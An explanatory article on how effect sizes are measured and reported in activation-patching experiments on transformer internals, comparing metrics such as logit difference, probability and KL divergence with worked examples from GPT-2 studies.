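# Statistical standards for effect sizes in causal interventions on neural network internals

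## What an intervention on a network's internals measures

Causal interventions are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher runs a network, overwrites some of the numbers inside it partway through, lets the computation finish, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. The change in output is the effect of the overwritten part, and its size is evidence about what that part does. Claims that one component copies names, or that certain layers hold facts about cities, rest largely on such effects.

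The size of an effect depends on the network, but also on how the researcher scores the output, what replaces the original numbers, and which inputs the experiment uses. Practice on these points varies widely. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, surveyed the field and found that most studies evaluate their results in ad hoc ways. Statistical standards for effect sizes are meant to settle when a measured change is large and specific enough to support the claim based on it.

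### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

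Each layer adds two things. Its attention heads, which work side by side, move information between positions, so that a head acting at the last word can bring in something from a name near the start. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at one position without drawing on the others. For position *i* and layer *l*, with *h* for the residual stream, *a* for the summed output of the heads and *m* for the output of the MLP, the update is

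*h*(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *l*) + *m*(*i*, *l*).

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only two tokens, with logits 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 10 to both logits would change neither probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

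A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular prompt, while its weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. A component is any part of the network whose activations a researcher can replace: one attention head, one MLP layer, or the residual stream at one layer and token position.

### One experiment in three runs

The standard experiment is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in".

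1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on this prompt, to which the right continuation is "Paris", and stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives a matched prompt that calls for a different answer. "The Colosseum is in" should lead to "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the activation with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower prompt. Everything downstream of that component then runs on the altered value.

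If the patched run's output moves toward "Paris", the component carried some of the information that separates the two landmarks. Suppose the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and it is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. The patch raised the score by 3, but "Rome" is still more likely than "Paris".

Activation patching measures only the effect of information that differs between two prompts. A prompt about the Colosseum carries many kinds of information, including that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of second prompt determines which of these is tested. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the processing of the landmark, while patching in activations from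 an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the processing of the language. A component whose activations are the same on both prompts shows no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily.

Patching can be done in two directions. Denoising, as above, puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to find what restores the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to find what breaks it. The two can give conflicting results for the same component. Ablation, a related method, replaces an activation with a value meant to remove its information, such as zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt.

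Studies also differ in the order of subtraction. From here on, a positive effect means that the component supports the behaviour. The effect is the patched score minus the corrupted score for denoising, and the clean score minus the patched score for noising. Mueller and colleagues also subtract the run with the intervention from the normal run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, subtract the clean run from the patched one, so a helpful component gets a negative score and a reader has to flip the sign before comparing.

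### From drug trials to language models

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its outcome. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin is called an indirect effect, and the aspirin is called a mediator.

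Researchers were already forcing individual neurons on or off in 2017 and 2018, but Mueller and colleagues say the approach spread after 2020. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated the neurons and attention heads of language models as mediators of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured how much of that change passed through one neuron by keeping the nurse sentence and setting only that neuron to its value from the "man" sentence. In a companion experiment on pronouns, they tested all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and found that intervening on ten heads together matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

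Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the method to factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. They took 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly and added random noise to the vectors of the subject in each prompt, which cut the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored one internal state at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the state at layer 15 had the largest average effect, raising the probability by 8.7 percentage points.

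### The indirect object identification task

Later in 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues) gave the field its most familiar test case, indirect object identification (IOI). The task uses unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The correct name is the indirect object (IO), and the repeated name is the subject (S), with its two occurrences labelled S1 and S2. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

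The model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero. Over 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, and it was higher on 99.3% of prompts. The model gave the correct name a mean probability of 49%.

Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, a subset of the network's components. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the direct contribution of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 with activations from a prompt about three unrelated people, the logit difference dropped sharply, so these heads have positive effects. Replacing the direct contribution of head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference,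 so these heads push against the correct answer and have negative effects.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it for this task because they can compare their results with much earlier work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) adds that the task's single-token answers are easy to score and that its templates vary along controlled dimensions. The same paper reports that the model gets 79.7% of its IOI prompts right, well below the 99.3% figure. The higher figure requires only that the model rank "Mary" above "John". Requiring "Mary" to rank above every other token in the vocabulary would give a lower figure. A difference in scoring or in prompts probably explains the gap, and both percentages are hard to interpret without their scoring rules.

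### Five choices inside one number

An effect size here is the average of a stated score over stated prompts under a stated intervention. If *e*(*x*) is the effect of patching a component on prompt pair *x*, the estimand, or target quantity, is the mean of *e*(*x*) over the population of pairs that the claim covers. A study estimates this mean by averaging *e*(*x*) over a finite number of pairs.

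The estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, depends on the intervention as well as the prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows this with a network that recognizes handwritten digits and a compressed version of it. Asiaee swapped hidden activations between pairs of images in both networks and counted how often their answers still agreed. The networks agreed in 98.4% of cases when each of 256 hidden units had a 10% chance of being swapped. The same two networks agreed in 55.9% of cases when the chance was 50%, and both figures are sound estimates of different quantities.

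The effect size in the Eiffel Tower example comes from a *sample* of one prompt pair and depends on several other choices. The patch raised the logit difference by 3. With probability as the *metric* and only the two cities as possible answers, the same patch raised "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.27, an effect of 0.25. *Normalization* divides the 3 by the gap of 8 between the clean and corrupted runs, which gives 0.375, or 37.5% of the behaviour recovered. A different *replacement activation*, such as one from a prompt about the Louvre, would test for different information. As a *control*, the researcher might patch a similar component that should play no part. If patching that component raised the logit difference by 2.5, only 0.5 of the original 3 would be specific to the component under study.

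Published experiments settle these matters in quite different ways.

| | Vig and colleagues, neurons | Meng and colleagues | Zhang and Nanda, IOI heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Ratio of two pronoun probabilities | Probability of the correct token | Logit difference, among others |
| Normalization | Relative to the ratio before the intervention | None | Logit difference divided by the clean–corrupted gap |
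| Replacement activation | From the same sentence with a gendered word | Clean value, put into a run with a noised subject | Clean value, put into a run with the second subject name swapped or noised |
| Control | Randomly initialized GPT-2 small | Other layers and positions | Spread of effects over all heads |
| Sample | 2,873 prompts | 1,000 facts | 500 prompts |

An effect of 0.1 would mean a 10% rise in a ratio in the first column, ten percentage points of probability in the second, and a tenth of the lost behaviour in the third, so readers cannot rank effects across the columns without further work.

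### Why a deterministic network needs statistics

A trained network has no patients who drop out and no instruments that drift. For a fixed prompt and a fixed intervention it returns the same output each time. It is also free of a difficulty that besets drug trials, where nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment: as Vig and colleagues note, a researcher can run the same sentence under both conditions. The effect on one prompt pair is therefore exact. (Random noise as a corruption is an exception, and Meng and colleagues repeated each text with ten different draws of it.)

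Uncertainty arises when we generalize from the tested prompts to the population they were drawn from. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task and found that they vary considerably between inputs from the same distribution, so a second sample of prompts would give a different average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise treats the questions in language model evaluations as draws from a larger, unseen population.

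Four standard terms describe this uncertainty. Suppose that patching a head on 100 independently drawn IOI prompts gives a mean effect of 0.60 logits.

- The **standard deviation** measures how far the effects on individual prompts typically lie from their mean. Let it be 0.80 here, so that the head does little or even harm on a fair number of prompts.
- The **standard error** measures how far the mean itself would typically move from one sample to another. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts: 0.80 / 10 = 0.08.
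- A **95% confidence interval** is a range built by a method that captures the population mean in 95% of repeated samples. With this many prompts it is roughly the mean plus or minus two standard errors, or 0.44 to 0.76.
- A **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true mean effect were zero. At 7.5 standard errors from zero it is far below one in a billion, but it is not the probability that the claim about the head is wrong.

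A standard deviation and a standard error look identical as error bars on a chart, but in this example they differ tenfold. The author guidelines in an appendix to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) require papers to state which one they show and what source of variation it captures. The source matters in patching studies because effects vary across components as well as prompts. Zhang and Nanda flag a head when its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean, with the standard deviation taken across heads. This indicates that the head stands out from the others, but does not measure how much its effect varies from prompt to prompt.

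Researchers also need statistics because they seldom begin with one head in mind. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call exploratory patching, they sweep over layers, positions and heads, then look closely at whatever stands out. If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any effect on average, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about seven. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and found apparently significant responses in its brain. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

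The same paper separates errors of estimation, which larger samples and corrections can reduce, from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, which more data does not fix. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the prompt distribution that produced them. In IOI, for example, when Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object a second time, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%. An effect averaged over the original templates is not an estimate for the altered prompts, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

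## Probability, logit difference, KL divergence and accuracy as measures of effect

In the Eiffel Tower example, one patch raised the logit difference by 3 and the probability of "Paris" by 0.25. The choice of metric hardly matters for a single patch, because anyone who knows the logits can convert one figure into the other. It matters when researchers rank components or set a threshold for calling one important, because the conversion depends on the logits before the patch. A component can therefore rank near the top on one metric and fall below the threshold on another.

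### What each metric computes

The table gives the common metrics for denoising. Here *r* is the correct token, *r*′ is a chosen wrong token (the rival), *z* is a token's logit, and *P* is its probability.

| Metric | Score for one run | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | *P*(*r*) | patched − corrupted |
| Log probability | ln *P*(*r*) | patched − corrupted |
| Logit difference | *z*(*r*) − *z*(*r*′) | patched − corrupted |
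| KL divergence from the clean run | Sum over all tokens *t* of *P*clean(*t*) × ln [*P*clean(*t*) / *P*(*t*)] | corrupted − patched |
| Accuracy | 1 if *r* has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | patched − corrupted |
| Rank | Number of tokens with a higher logit than *r* | corrupted − patched |

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the only one of these measures that uses the whole output distribution of the clean run. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Lower scores are better for KL and rank, so the subtraction is reversed for these two, and a positive effect in every row means that the patch helped.

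The logit difference between the correct token *r* and a rival *r*′ equals ln *P*(*r*) − ln *P*(*r*′), the log odds of *r* against *r*′. The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, so it cancels, and the logits of other tokens do not affect the result. Raising the logit difference by 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, whatever they were before.

Some studies use the correct token's logit alone to measure effects. A single logit has no natural zero point, but Heimersheim and Nanda report that the metric tends to work in practice, particularly with software that centres the logits on zero.

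### One example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens: the correct one, the rival and one other. The logits appear in that order.

| Change | Logits | *P*(correct) | ln *P*(correct) | Logit difference | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to a correct token that is far behind | (0, 4, 2) → (2, 4, 2) | 0.02 → 0.11 | −4.14 → −2.24 | −4 → −2 | rival → rival |
| Add 2 to a correct token that is level with the rival | (4, 4, 2) → (6, 4, 2) | 0.47 → 0.87 | −0.76 → −0.14 | 0 → 2 | tie → correct |
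| Subtract 2 from a correct token that is far behind | (0, 4, 2) → (−2, 4, 2) | 0.016 → 0.002 | −4.14 → −6.13 | −4 → −6 | rival → rival |
| Add 2 to both the correct token and the rival | (2, 2, 4) → (4, 4, 4) | 0.11 → 0.33 | −2.24 → −1.10 | 0 → 0 | other → three-way tie |

In the top two rows, a component adds 2 to the correct logit, and the logit difference rises by 2 both times. The probability rises by about 0.09 from the low starting point and by about 0.40 from the level one. Log probability reverses the order, rising by 1.90 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, because it cannot go above zero and flattens out once the correct token leads. The second patch's effect is therefore about four times as large as the first's when measured by probability, about a third as large by log probability, and the same size by logit difference.

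Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the logit scale is closest to how a transformer works. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logit difference is roughly a linear function of that stream, so a component can easily contribute a fixed number of logits but not a fixed number of percentage points. They give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has occurred twice. This adds 1 to the logit difference on every IOI prompt, but the effect on probability depends on what the other components contribute. The argument is approximate, since transformers rescale the residual stream before converting it to logits, and some components contribute different amounts depending on how far ahead the correct answer already is.

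The third row shows a harmful component. It lowers the correct logit by 2, as large a change as the others. Log probability and logit difference both fall by about 2, but probability falls by only 0.014 because it was already close to zero and cannot go below it. A drop that small would disappear when averaged with small positive and negative effects from a hundred other heads.

The last row shows the opposite problem. A component that raises both candidates triples the probability of the correct token without helping the model choose between them. In IOI, this would be a head that boosts all names. Zhang and Nanda hold that such a head, however important, does not belong in the IOI circuit, and that the logit difference is valuable because it excludes the head. But if the claim is about how the model comes to produce a name at all, instead of a verb or an article, the head is part of the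 answer and the logit difference is the wrong metric.

KL divergence needs a clean run to compare with. Suppose the clean run's logits are (4, 0, 2) and the corrupted run's are (0, 4, 2). The divergence between them is 3.40. A patch that adds 2 to the correct logit in the corrupted run reduces it to 1.77, and a patch that subtracts 2 raises it to 5.12, so KL clearly registers the harmful component. It also responds to changes unrelated to the two candidates. Raising only the third token's logit, from 2 to 4, raises the divergence from 3.40 to 3.73 but leaves the logit difference at −4.

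In noising experiments, KL divergence doesn't show whether a component is helpful or harmful. The experiment starts from the clean run, where the divergence is zero, and any disturbance increases it. If knocking out a helpful component lowers the correct logit from 4 to 2, the divergence rises to 0.35. If knocking out a harmful component raises that logit from 4 to 6, the divergence rises to 0.14. Both components appear to matter, but a second metric is needed to show that their effects are opposite.

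Accuracy and rank change only when one token overtakes another. Suppose three components each add 1.5 to the correct logit in the run at (0, 4, 2). Patching any one of them alone doesn't make the correct token the top choice, so each has an accuracy effect of zero. Patching all three adds 4.5, which does make it the top choice. If a researcher restored them in sequence, the entire accuracy effect would be attributed to the third. Heimersheim and Nanda show a similar problem in GPT-2 medium on an Eiffel Tower prompt. As they patch successive layers, the rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit passes those of the last competitors, and is flat elsewhere. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a sudden jump in probability, after which probability and log probability level off. The layer that appears to matter most would therefore depend on which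 of the four metrics the researcher used.

Accuracy measures whether the model answers correctly, which is what many readers ultimately care about. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it suitable for confirmatory experiments, which test a complete proposed circuit and should give a result close to a yes or a no. It works poorly for finding components that each contribute only partially.

### How much the metric changed published results

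Zhang and Nanda tested the choice of metric on several tasks. Factual recall mattered most, because Meng and colleagues had used probability to locate it at the last token of the subject. For this task, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts with matching lengths and different answers, such as prompts asking for the cities of the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple. GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts. Zhang and Nanda patched the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position.

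To compare positions, they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens, so a ratio above 1 means the last token has the larger total effect. The ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference when they corrupted prompts by swapping in the other subject, and 1.74 and 0.77 respectively when they added noise to the subject. In the noise experiment, the last token therefore has the larger total effect when measured by probability, but the middle tokens do when measured by logit difference. The pattern was the same for other window sizes and for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

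Each ratio compares effects on the same metric, so the difference in units cancels out. The gap probably comes from the curve in the three-token example: a patch at a middle token may add a fair amount to the correct logit but leave the probability near zero, while a somewhat stronger patch at the last token moves the answer into the steep part of the curve. Heimersheim and Nanda call the resulting charts "overly sharp". Measured in logits, the last subject token still has a small lead in the subject-swap experiment, but that lead is much weaker evidence of a special role than a ratio above 4.

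Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject (S2) in indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. They then patched one attention head at a time and listed the heads that passed their threshold of two standard deviations.

| Corruption of S2 | Metric | Heads with positive effects | Heads with negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by the indirect object's name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
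| Replaced by the indirect object's name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replaced by the indirect object's name | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise added | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise added | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise added | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

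When the name is replaced, the three metrics identify the same five helpful heads and differ only on 11.10, one of the two harmful heads in the IOI circuit, which probability misses. The correct name has an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. The mean effect over heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the lower threshold at −0.027. A harmful head would have to remove nearly all of the remaining probability to reach that threshold, and 11.10 scored −0.022. When noise is used instead, the correct name has a probability of about 0.13 in the corrupted run, and both harmful heads pass the threshold.

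Zhang and Nanda then strengthened the corruption by replacing all three names with unrelated ones, which lowered the probability of the original correct name to 0.0005. Logit difference still detected the harmful heads, but probability now detected neither.

KL divergence performed less consistently than the table suggests. In another version of the experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced S1 and the indirect object with random names and left S2 alone. With logit difference they found the three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and both harmful heads. With KL they found the name movers but neither harmful head, and with probability only 9.9. Even if a metric can in principle register a harmful component, that component's effect may not stand out from the rest.

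In two smaller tests, the choice of metric also affected which heads were detected. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda replaced the starting year with one ending in 01 and detected heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 on all three metrics. They detected head 6.9 only with logit difference and KL, head 10.4 only with logit difference, and head 10.7, as a harmful head, only with KL. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, they detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 on every metric at the last token position. These two heads usually had the largest effects, and earlier work had found that they move the answer directly to the output. With logit difference, Zhang and Nanda also detected two more heads at that position and three at an earlier one.

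In these tasks, heads with large effects were still detected when the metric changed, but those with marginal effects often were not. Part of this disagreement arises because the detection threshold depends on the standard deviation across heads, which differs between metrics. A metric that exaggerates the few largest effects increases the standard deviation, which makes moderate effects harder to detect.

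Relative changes in probability can exaggerate effects even more. For arithmetic prompts in GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues (2023) averaged the proportional rise in the correct answer's probability and the proportional fall in the rival's. Zhang and Nanda reproduced this metric's very pronounced peak and traced it to the denominator. The corrupted run usually gives the correct answer a tiny probability, and dividing by it magnifies the differences between layers. A rise from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a 1,000% increase, compared with 25% for a rise from 0.40 to 0.50.

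Other studies have found little difference between metrics. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compared the correct answer's logit, the rival's logit and the difference between them, and reported no significant difference in the flow of information they revealed. In *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how Llama-3.1-8B follows instructions, heatmaps of important heads and neurons looked nearly identical whether the researchers used KL divergence or the similarity of an internal vector to a reference vector. Both comparisons are visual or qualitative and concern the broad pattern of where effects occur. They are compatible with Zhang and Nanda's results, in which the metrics disagreed mostly about harmful heads, borderline heads and the relative size of two effects.

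### The case for logit difference, and a false positive

Zhang and Nanda recommend against probability in general because it can overlook harmful components, and they find logit difference a convincing choice for locating behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute many metrics and look briefly at all of them. Running the network takes most of the compute, so additional metrics add almost none, and agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone. When the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

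They also identify the main weakness of logit difference, which is that it can rise either because the correct answer's logit rose or because the rival's fell. The corrupted run usually favours the rival strongly, so any patch that damages the network and flattens its output will look helpful. If a patch to the earlier corrupted run, with logits (0, 4, 2), does so much damage that all the logits become equal, the logit difference rises from −4 to 0. That is halfway to its clean value of 4, although the patch carried no information about the answer. In a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the correct token would then have a probability of 0.00002. Its probability would not have improved, and its log probability would probably have fallen.

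The remedy is to report the separate log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers as well as the logit difference between them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for 160 prompt pairs in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. If the difference rises while the clean answer's log probability stays flat or falls, the patch has only made the corrupted answer less likely, not the clean answer more likely.

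*Test, then Route* (2026) studies how models follow conditional rules given in a prompt by having them choose between two labels. The paper counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the two labels together still hold at least 0.30 of the probability. This excludes patches that spread the probability over thousands of irrelevant tokens. The paper reports the flips alongside a graded measure based on the logit difference, so readers can distinguish a partial shift from a complete one. The 0.30 cut-off is a convention, and a study that uses such a cut-off should show whether a somewhat different value changes the result.

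Logit difference can also change a great deal without changing the model's answer. Suppose patching a component raises it from 5 to 11 on one prompt and lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5 on another. The mean effect is +2.5, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because the model preferred the correct answer on both prompts before the patch and prefers the wrong one on the second prompt after it. Both measurements are correct, but a claim that the component "helps the model answer correctly" needs evidence from accuracy.

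### Tasks without a single rival

In IOI, the obvious wrong answer is the subject's name. Many tasks have no obvious wrong answer, so the result also depends on which one is chosen for comparison. One approach is to compare the correct option with all the alternatives. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies a model that expresses confidence in ten classes, such as "Highly likely" for 80–90%, and measures the logit of the class chosen in the clean run minus the mean logit of the other nine. For multiple-choice questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four. It does this because some components support the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong options, which the correct option's logit alone would not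 show. It also records whether the correct option's logit became the highest of the four.

Comparing mean logits rather than sums matters when the groups differ in size. In the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all later years and subtracted the sum for all earlier years. If the starting year ends in 45, there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the score by 9 without changing the output probabilities. Subtracting one mean from the other avoids this, and so does fixing the average logit at zero.

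KL divergence is the more natural choice when the question concerns the output as a whole. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for circuit discovery because it tracks the full distribution and does not require a rival answer for comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a proposed circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can match or exceed the full model's logit difference, and so appear complete. Conmy and colleagues (2023) proposed KL divergence as a response, since it penalizes departures from the full model in either direction. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also picks up a lot of variation unrelated to the task, and they regard the problem of harmful components as unsolved.

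KL has no ceiling, so a few prompts on which the patched run gives almost no probability to a token that the clean run favours can dominate an average. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It compares each of the two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the two KL values:

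JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*).

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first and always lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693). Its bounded range makes it easier to average and to build confidence intervals for, but it also compresses large differences, so it separates a bad patch from a disastrous one less clearly than KL does.

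Asiaee measured how much the choice of discrepancy matters after accounting for sampling error. After swapping activations in the digit-recognition network and its compressed version, Asiaee scored the difference between their outputs in three ways: whether the predicted digits differed, the KL divergence, and the straight-line (*L*2) distance between the two output vectors. Asiaee capped the last two at 1 and defined fidelity as 1 minus the average discrepancy.

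Fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all three scores when each hidden unit had a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of being swapped, and the confidence intervals, each 0.067 wide, overlapped. At a 50% chance, fidelity was 0.674 when Asiaee counted differing digits and 0.578 with clipped KL, and the two intervals were about 0.03 apart.

The agreement under mild swaps is weak evidence that the metrics agree in general, because every measure of discrepancy is close to zero when two networks behave almost identically. The separation under strong swaps also needs careful interpretation. All three scores run from 0 to 1, but a KL of 1 is the point at which clipping begins and does not correspond to a different digit. The experiment shows that a threshold such as "fidelity above 0.6" can be met on one metric and missed on another, but it does not show which metric is more accurate.

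### Answers longer than one token

All the metrics so far score a single token. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, observes that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability deals with single-token tasks. Scoring only the first token of a longer answer can fail completely. If a tokenizer splits 142 into "14" and "2", and 147 into "14" and "7", both answers begin with the same token, so the logit difference between their first tokens is zero in every run.

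*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that process images and text read values from bar charts, scores the complete answer. The researchers supply the answer token by token, whatever the model would have written itself, and record the probability of each token given the ones before it. This procedure is called teacher forcing. For an answer *a* with *T* tokens, the score is

*S*(*a*) = ln *P*(*a*₁) + ln *P*(*a*₂ given *a*₁) + … + ln *P*(*a*T given all earlier tokens).

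The margin is the score of the original chart's answer minus the score of the altered chart's answer. If the answers are 142 and 147, the shared "14" cancels. If the model then gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and "7" a probability of 0.1, the margin is ln 7, or 1.95. When each answer is one token, the margin is the ordinary logit difference.

The same subtraction works for whole responses. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) takes the log probability of a response that people preferred minus that of one they did not, and measures how this margin changes when one layer's activations are patched between the versions of a model before and after preference tuning. Differences in response length can create a new form of the false positive described above. If a damaging patch halves the probability of every token, a 40-token response loses 27.7 in log probability and a 20-token response loses 13.9.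 The margin therefore moves by 13.9 in favour of the shorter response, regardless of content. Using responses of equal length, or reporting a separate score for each response, would expose this.

Sun extends KL divergence to several tokens in two ways. Next-token patching sums the KL divergence at each position of the answer, given the expected tokens at earlier positions. Joint-token patching takes the KL divergence between the two distributions over entire answers. For two tokens, it averages the divergence at the second position over all first tokens the unpatched model might produce.

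Suppose the unpatched model begins its answer with the expected token 90% of the time and another token 10% of the time, and the patch does not change these probabilities. The patch changes the distribution of the second token by a KL of 0.2 after the expected token and 3.0 after the other token. Next-token patching gives 0.2, while joint-token patching gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.48. The joint version includes the patch's effect after unexpected tokens, but the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length that researchers can only approximate this measure. Sun used the next-token version to study addition in Gemma 2 2B, where each problem has one correct answer and the expected tokens are clear.

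In free text, a behaviour such as refusing a request spans many tokens and has no single correct wording. People or another language model can judge the text that a patched model writes, but *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025) notes that such judgments are costly and give only coarse feedback on an intervention. Its later version, *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026), starts from pairs of long responses that differ in the behaviour, such as verse and prose, and scores an attention head by how far patching it shifts log probability from the original response to the contrasting one.

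This score measures the probability the model assigns to two fixed texts, not what it would write. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore altered the activations of the highest-scoring heads during generation to steer what the models wrote. In three language models, a small set of these heads steered refusal, sycophancy and style better than heads chosen with probes, which are classifiers trained to detect the behaviour from activations, so the score evidently captures something that matters for free text. But it still depends on the contrasting responses, which take the place of the rival token, and a differently worded set could favour different heads.

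## Effects expressed as a share of the behaviour recovered

The 37.5% in the Eiffel Tower example is a normalized recovery: the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For denoising,

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

For noising, only the numerator changes, to the clean score minus the patched score.

Researchers divide an effect by the gap between the two runs because that gap varies between prompts, tasks and models. A gain of one logit recovers half of the behaviour when the runs differ by 2 logits, and a tenth when they differ by 10. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model picks the largest of several numbers, the gaps averaged 10 to 13 logits, and dividing by them put effects from different sites and kinds of prompt on one scale.

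The percentage recovered still depends on the metric, so it means little unless the study names the metric. In the three-token example, the clean logits were (4, 0, 2) and the corrupted logits were (0, 4, 2). A patch that adds 2 to the correct token's logit recovers 25% of the logit difference, 11% of the probability and 48% of the KL divergence.

### What 0, 1 and other values mean

A recovery of 0 means the patch left the score where it was in the corrupted run. In the Eiffel Tower example, the score runs from −4 in the corrupted run to 4 in the clean run, so "Paris" and "Rome" are level at a recovery of 0.5, not 0. A recovery of 1 means the patched score equals the clean score, although the rest of the output may differ.

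A negative recovery means the patch moved the score away from its clean value. If the patched score were −5, the recovery would be −12.5%. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets negative values this way.

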